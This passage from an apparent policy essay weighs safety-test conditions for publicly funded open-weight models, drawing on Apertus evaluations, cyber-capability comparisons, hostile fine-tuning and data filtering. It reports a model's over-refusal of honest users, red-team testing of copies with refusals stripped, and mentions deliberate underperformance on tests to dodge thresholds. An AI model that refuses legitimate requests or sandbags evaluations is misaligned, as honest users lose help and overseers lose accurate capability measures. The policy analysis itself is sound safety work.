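|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 35.2 | 51.4 |
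| Apertus 1.5 8B | 26.5 | 53.5 |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 31.9 | 54.9 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 29.1 | 56.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.0 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.6 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.2 | 57.1 |

Version 1.5 resists harmful requests better than version 1.0 but still complies with more than a quarter of them. The smaller model complied with only 1.3 percent of plain requests but 31.5 percent of disguised ones. It also became very cautious with honest users. On a difficult set of requests that tend to sound worse than they are, its refusal rate rose from 3.6 percent after the first round of instruction training to 81.5 percent by the end. Some of those requests deserve a refusal, so the second figure overstates the problem, but the rise is large. A funder that required only a minimum refusal score could easily end up with a model like this, which refuses many honest users while still complying with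 many disguised harmful requests.

Xu and colleagues write that the main defense against misuse of Apertus is its limited ability rather than its refusals. That makes the manual evaluation the more important test. The team questioned each release candidate in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. For dangers that came from a malicious user, the team also tested copies with the refusals removed.

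Three outside organizations got early access to the models, including the copies without refusals. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, looked at hacking. The Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the Swiss defense department, assessed the models' overall risk. Spiez Laboratory, which belongs to the Federal Office for Civil Protection, looked at chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

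| Danger | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Weapons of mass harm | Without refusals, the models gave realistic-looking instructions, but none complete enough to follow at home and none that added to what is on the web |
| Military and dual-use knowledge | Nothing useful, with or without refusals |
| Hacking | Limited usefulness, well below other common open-weight models, and output too unreliable to automate attacks |
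| Help with sexual abuse, including of children | Better refusals than version 1.0; without refusals, no more compliant than similar modified models that people can already download |
| Harmful health advice | The models warned users, except in Serbian |

The team designed the weapons test around a moderately skilled person working at home. They left out biological and nuclear weapons because such a person could not get the equipment or materials to make them. Xu and colleagues consider tests for those weapons important for frontier models but not a main concern for a medium-sized one. Limiting the test this way is a sensible way for a small team to save effort, but it leaves out a skilled user who already has a laboratory. Spiez Laboratory may have considered that case, but Xu and colleagues do not report its findings separately.

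The team approved the models for release even though they failed the health test in Serbian, partly because they did better than other common open-weight models. This judgment of marginal risk depends heavily on the comparison, and a Serbian speaker who follows the bad advice could still be harmed.

The team also ran out of time for a benchmark on how people relate to AI systems, and only partially tested for help with suicide and self-harm.

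Apertus is unusually open, with public weights, training data and code, but the team withholds the criteria for the manual evaluation because they could help malicious users. It provides the review report on request. Outsiders can therefore retrace how the team built the model much more easily than how it decided the model was safe to release. Users must also accept a use policy before they download the weights, which lets the team reach them with updates. However, the Apache 2.0 license allows people to pass on copies, so anyone determined can get the weights without accepting the policy.

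### Who required the tests

The funder of Apertus does not seem to have required safety tests. In its 2025 *Call for Large Grants*, the Swiss AI Initiative asked applicants to describe ethical considerations and to follow Swiss law and the relevant EU rules. Projects might also have to help document their models and training data in case authorities or courts later asked for this information. The Initiative's 2026 *4th Call for Large Projects* lists "ethical AI use and regulatory compliance" among seven criteria, of which a proposal should match several, so a proposal could apparently succeed without meeting that one. Neither call mentions a test for dangerous abilities or a power to delay a release. But these are general calls, and the CSCS grant that supported Apertus could contain further conditions.

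European law probably did not require the tests either. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the AI Act reserves its substantial risk-management duties for models that pose a systemic risk. The usual threshold is 10^25 training operations. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and has trained on about 17 trillion tokens over both versions, which by the standard formula comes to about 7 × 10^24 operations, or roughly 70 percent of the threshold.

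The developers most likely did the manual evaluation voluntarily. They could skip it for the next version, or release the model after a bad result, without breaking any publicly visible rule. A grant condition would make the practice harder to abandon when a deadline is close or the staff changes.

The Swiss government took part as a tester, since two of the three outside evaluators belong to its defense department. An American agency could likewise ask CAISI or a national laboratory to test the models the agency funds, so that each university would not have to hire weapons experts.

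### The case for conditions

Most of the people on either side of this question are arguing about open-weight releases in general, and few of them discuss grants.

The first argument for requiring tests is that nobody can recall open weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concludes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that releasing a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Testing is therefore most useful before release.

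The government can also attach conditions to its funding without a new law, as it did with the DNA screening rule. A funding condition is therefore much easier to adopt than a licensing system, though it covers only a small part of the market.

The third argument is that attackers already use open models, and the evidence for it grew quickly in late 2026.

### Open models in cyberattacks

On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the lower cost of attacking largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to closed ones. A release condition could affect only the open models, so it would not address the frameworks or the resold access.

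The NCSC also saw nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers exploited, and it judged that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Earlier that month, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, gave a similar account of AI in general in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Horne worries that attackers can now find and use old, tolerated flaws on a huge scale.

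Even though the models don't let attackers do anything they could not do before, there is still a reason to test them, because speed, persistence and price matter too. An evaluator who checks only for new capabilities would miss a model that makes an existing attack forty times cheaper. AISI measured some price differences of about that size. On tasks that both models always solved, the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

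When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a security flaw, the fix can become public before users receive the update. In a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, researchers found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn such fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It did this for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each.

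Some of these models did little to block dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, the previous version, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. But Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B, another Chinese open model, had by far the best HarmBench score in the Apertus comparison.

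In July 2026, AISI found that leading open models trailed closed models in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The first of its two kinds of test was a set of 70 separate tasks, ranging from ones that suit a technical person with little security experience to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier.

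The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a whole network. In the main one, a model had to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks, and they lacked active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

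In October, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so Epoch's higher figure does not show that the gap had widened again. AISI also warned that it could not predict from its July result whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

AISI values the gap as time for defenders to find and fix flaws, much as NTIA valued it as a "policymaking runway" for officials. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, is more pessimistic and agrees with the intelligence agencies of five English-speaking countries that nobody can keep these abilities in friendly hands any longer. If that is right, defenders should hurry, and a release condition could still help them, because seeing test results a month before the weights are released would show them what to prepare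 for.

None of these reports covers a publicly funded American open model. They therefore provide much stronger evidence for testing capable open models than for testing every model a public agency pays for.

### Objections and replies

The strongest objection to requiring tests is that publicly funded models are less capable than frontier models, so releasing them adds little risk. The leaders of Apertus say roughly this about their own work. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", and it performed well below other open models in the outside hacking test. The White House's reported decision to exempt American open models from its testing program fits this view.

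It would be hard to dispute this for the models that exist now.

The Apertus team knows its models are weak at hacking because somebody tested them. Plans for funded models are also becoming more ambitious. DOE and Arcee AI plan a science model with about a trillion parameters, and Lambert wants American open models to be the best in the world. A condition in a five-year award has to suit the last model as well as the first. The weakness of some models is therefore a good reason to keep their tests light, but not to skip testing.

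Tests also take time and staff, as the unfinished Apertus benchmark shows. In 2025, the Swiss AI Initiative had about 2 million francs to staff all its new projects, with at most 1 million for each, and each project had a year to finish. A few specialists in weapons or hacking would use up a large share of that money.

A funder can address this by paying for the tests itself and starting with the cheap ones. At the prices AISI gives, ten long runs on a simulated network would cost about $460 for GLM-5.2 and $12 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those figures exclude the cost of the experts who build the networks and interpret the results, but one government team can build a test once and use it on many models. Laboratory studies with volunteers would still be slow and expensive, so a funder should ask for them only when the results of a cheaper test justify it.

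Officials might also use safety conditions to control what researchers publish. Lambert and Xu fear that government rules could end open-source AI by accident. Political appointees now review discretionary awards. If an award let an official hold back a model until it was "safe", an appointee who disliked the model's answers about elections could block its release by calling it unsafe.

Careful drafting would remove much of this danger. The award could specify which abilities count, such as help with weapons or hacking, and who will judge the result. It could also give the agency 30 days to object in writing, after which the laboratory may release the model. A lighter version would require the laboratory to test the model and report the result before release, but give officials no veto. That protects researchers better, but a laboratory could release the model even after an alarming result.

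Secret test criteria are a harder problem. The Apertus team has good reason to hide its criteria, but if an official could block a model based on a secret test, outsiders couldn't tell a real danger from a pretext. The funder could let a second group of evaluators, independent of the agency, see the criteria and check the result.

Finally, Ai2 and Lambert argue that full openness serves safety. AISI agrees in part, since some of its own researchers need access to weights. The Apertus team has set up a public platform, Apertus Claritas, for studying how its models work internally. In one study, researchers tried to use a model's internal activity to detect when it was making things up. Their method worked on a Llama model but failed on Apertus until they found that the signals inside Apertus grew about a hundredfold toward its deeper layers and corrected for this.

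As with Ai2's models, a short delay would preserve most of these benefits. The Apertus team gave 15 organizations the weights of version 1.5 a month before the public release so that about 50 engineers and experts could check that the models ran properly. They found problems the team had missed. A funder could ask for similar early access for safety researchers, who would do some of the testing.

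### A worst-case fine-tuning test

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss in 2025 is the best-known example of a test made for open weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to do what a capable attacker might do after release. They trained one copy of the model on tasks related to biological threats, with access to web browsing, and another on hacking competitions, aiming to make each as capable as possible in its area. They then compared these copies with other open and closed models.

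OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the two questions behind the test. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to the company's "High" level of danger in biology and chemistry or in hacking. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even strong fine-tuning did not bring the model to that level. The copies fine-tuned to be hostile also did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" level too.

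The company then asked whether the release would significantly advance open models' abilities in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might extend those abilities, but only slightly, and these results contributed to the decision to release it.

A funder would need to decide what happens when a model reaches a dangerous level but adds little to models that people can already download. The laboratory would hold the model back based on the first finding, but would probably publish it based on the second. OpenAI did not face this choice because both of its findings supported release.

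The result also depends on the tester's skill. OpenAI used what it calls its "field-leading training stack". A university team with fewer chips and less experience would attack its model less effectively, so the model could pass because the test was poor. A government evaluator with its own computers could test models more consistently. Even then, the test covers only the methods that exist at the time, while people can keep improving a published model for years.

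The computing need not be a great burden for a laboratory that trains large models. Ai2's extra training for Olmo 3.1 took about 4,700 chip-days. A hostile run of that size would take just under five days on 1,024 chips at full efficiency. Expert time and security good enough to protect the hostile copy would probably be scarcer than computing.

This test fits well with a duty to publish the training data, with one exception. The laboratory can release everything it used to build the real model, but it must withhold the hostile copies and the material it used to train them. OpenAI did not release its own hostile copies. If public money pays for the test, a rule requiring publication of all models and data from the award could cover the hostile copies, so the award should state that they are exempt.

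### Filtering the training data

A funder could also ask the laboratory to remove dangerous material from the training data before training a model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the main experiment on this. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and for some of them filtered out text related to biological threats. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge.

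The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Filtering lasted far longer than defenses that developers add after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information if they were given it, for example through a search tool.

That weakness matters for public programs, which increasingly fund agents that search and read papers. A filtered model with a good search tool could find some of the information its developers removed from its training data. Filtering therefore protects best against a person who relies on what the model learned in training.

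Filtering does not always work, and Casper and colleagues cite a failed attempt on gpt-oss. Apertus gives some idea of what happens when developers don't try to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model. Xu and colleagues' summary of their data measures covers personal information, toxic text and copyright but doesn't mention weapons knowledge. Their models' scores on hazardous knowledge rose by about two points from version 1.0 to 1.5, along with general ability.

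Filtering would also be a strange condition for some of the models that NSF and DOE want. A model that helps biologists understand viruses must be trained on papers about viruses, and a filter cannot always separate the useful papers from the dangerous ones. The problem is probably worse for hacking, since programmers need much the same knowledge to fix a flaw as attackers need to exploit it. Filtering makes more sense for a general-purpose model, whose users would rarely miss a narrow part of virology.

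A laboratory can filter dangerous documents out of its training data and still meet a duty to publish everything it trained on, which lets outsiders check the filtering. But publishing a list of the removed documents would guide people to the material the laboratory wanted to keep out of the model. If the laboratory starts from a public dataset, as the Apertus team does, anyone could also identify the removed documents by comparing the original with the filtered version. A funder should therefore exempt the list from the duty to publish, and should not count on filtering to stop a group with enough money to repeat the training.

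### Duties above a measured ability

The third option is to leave most models alone and require serious tests only for those that show a worrying level of ability. European law uses training compute for a similar purpose, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls the EU's compute threshold the most concrete of several ways to identify a model with systemic risk.

Compute is a poor guide to what specialized models can do, so a public funder could test their abilities directly. The funder would have to decide what level is acceptable, because no major framework has yet defined acceptable risk in measurable terms, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026).

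AISI's comparison suggests one way to set the level. A funder could give every large model a cheap set of automated tests in hacking and biology. If the model did worse than the best closed models of 12 months earlier, the laboratory could publish it at once. Otherwise, the laboratory would have to run a worst-case fine-tuning test and let outside evaluators see the model before release. GLM-5.2 would have needed these further checks because it was only four to seven months behind in hacking. Apertus 1.5 could almost certainly have been published at once.

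The 12-month level would rise as closed models improved, so a model that needed the full test in 2026 might not need it in 2027, even though it was no less dangerous. The justification would be that defenders had had a year to prepare. This is plausible for software flaws that people can fix, but much weaker for biological weapons, because a year may not be enough to develop or stockpile a vaccine. A funder could use a moving level for hacking and a fixed one for biology.

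Laboratories might also try to stay below the threshold by making a model do badly on the first tests. Full openness makes that harder to hide, since outsiders can inspect the training data and test the saved checkpoints later. Public training data also lets anyone search for test questions, whose presence could let a model score well without having the ability being tested.

This approach interferes least with a duty to publish all the training data. Nothing changes for models below the line. The laboratory could publish the papers and code for a model above the line during the tests, but hold back the weights. It should usually hold back the training data until the tests end too, because a rich group could use the data and code to build the model itself. Few groups could do that within a month or two, so the funder could allow the data to be released earlier when other researchers urgently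 need it.
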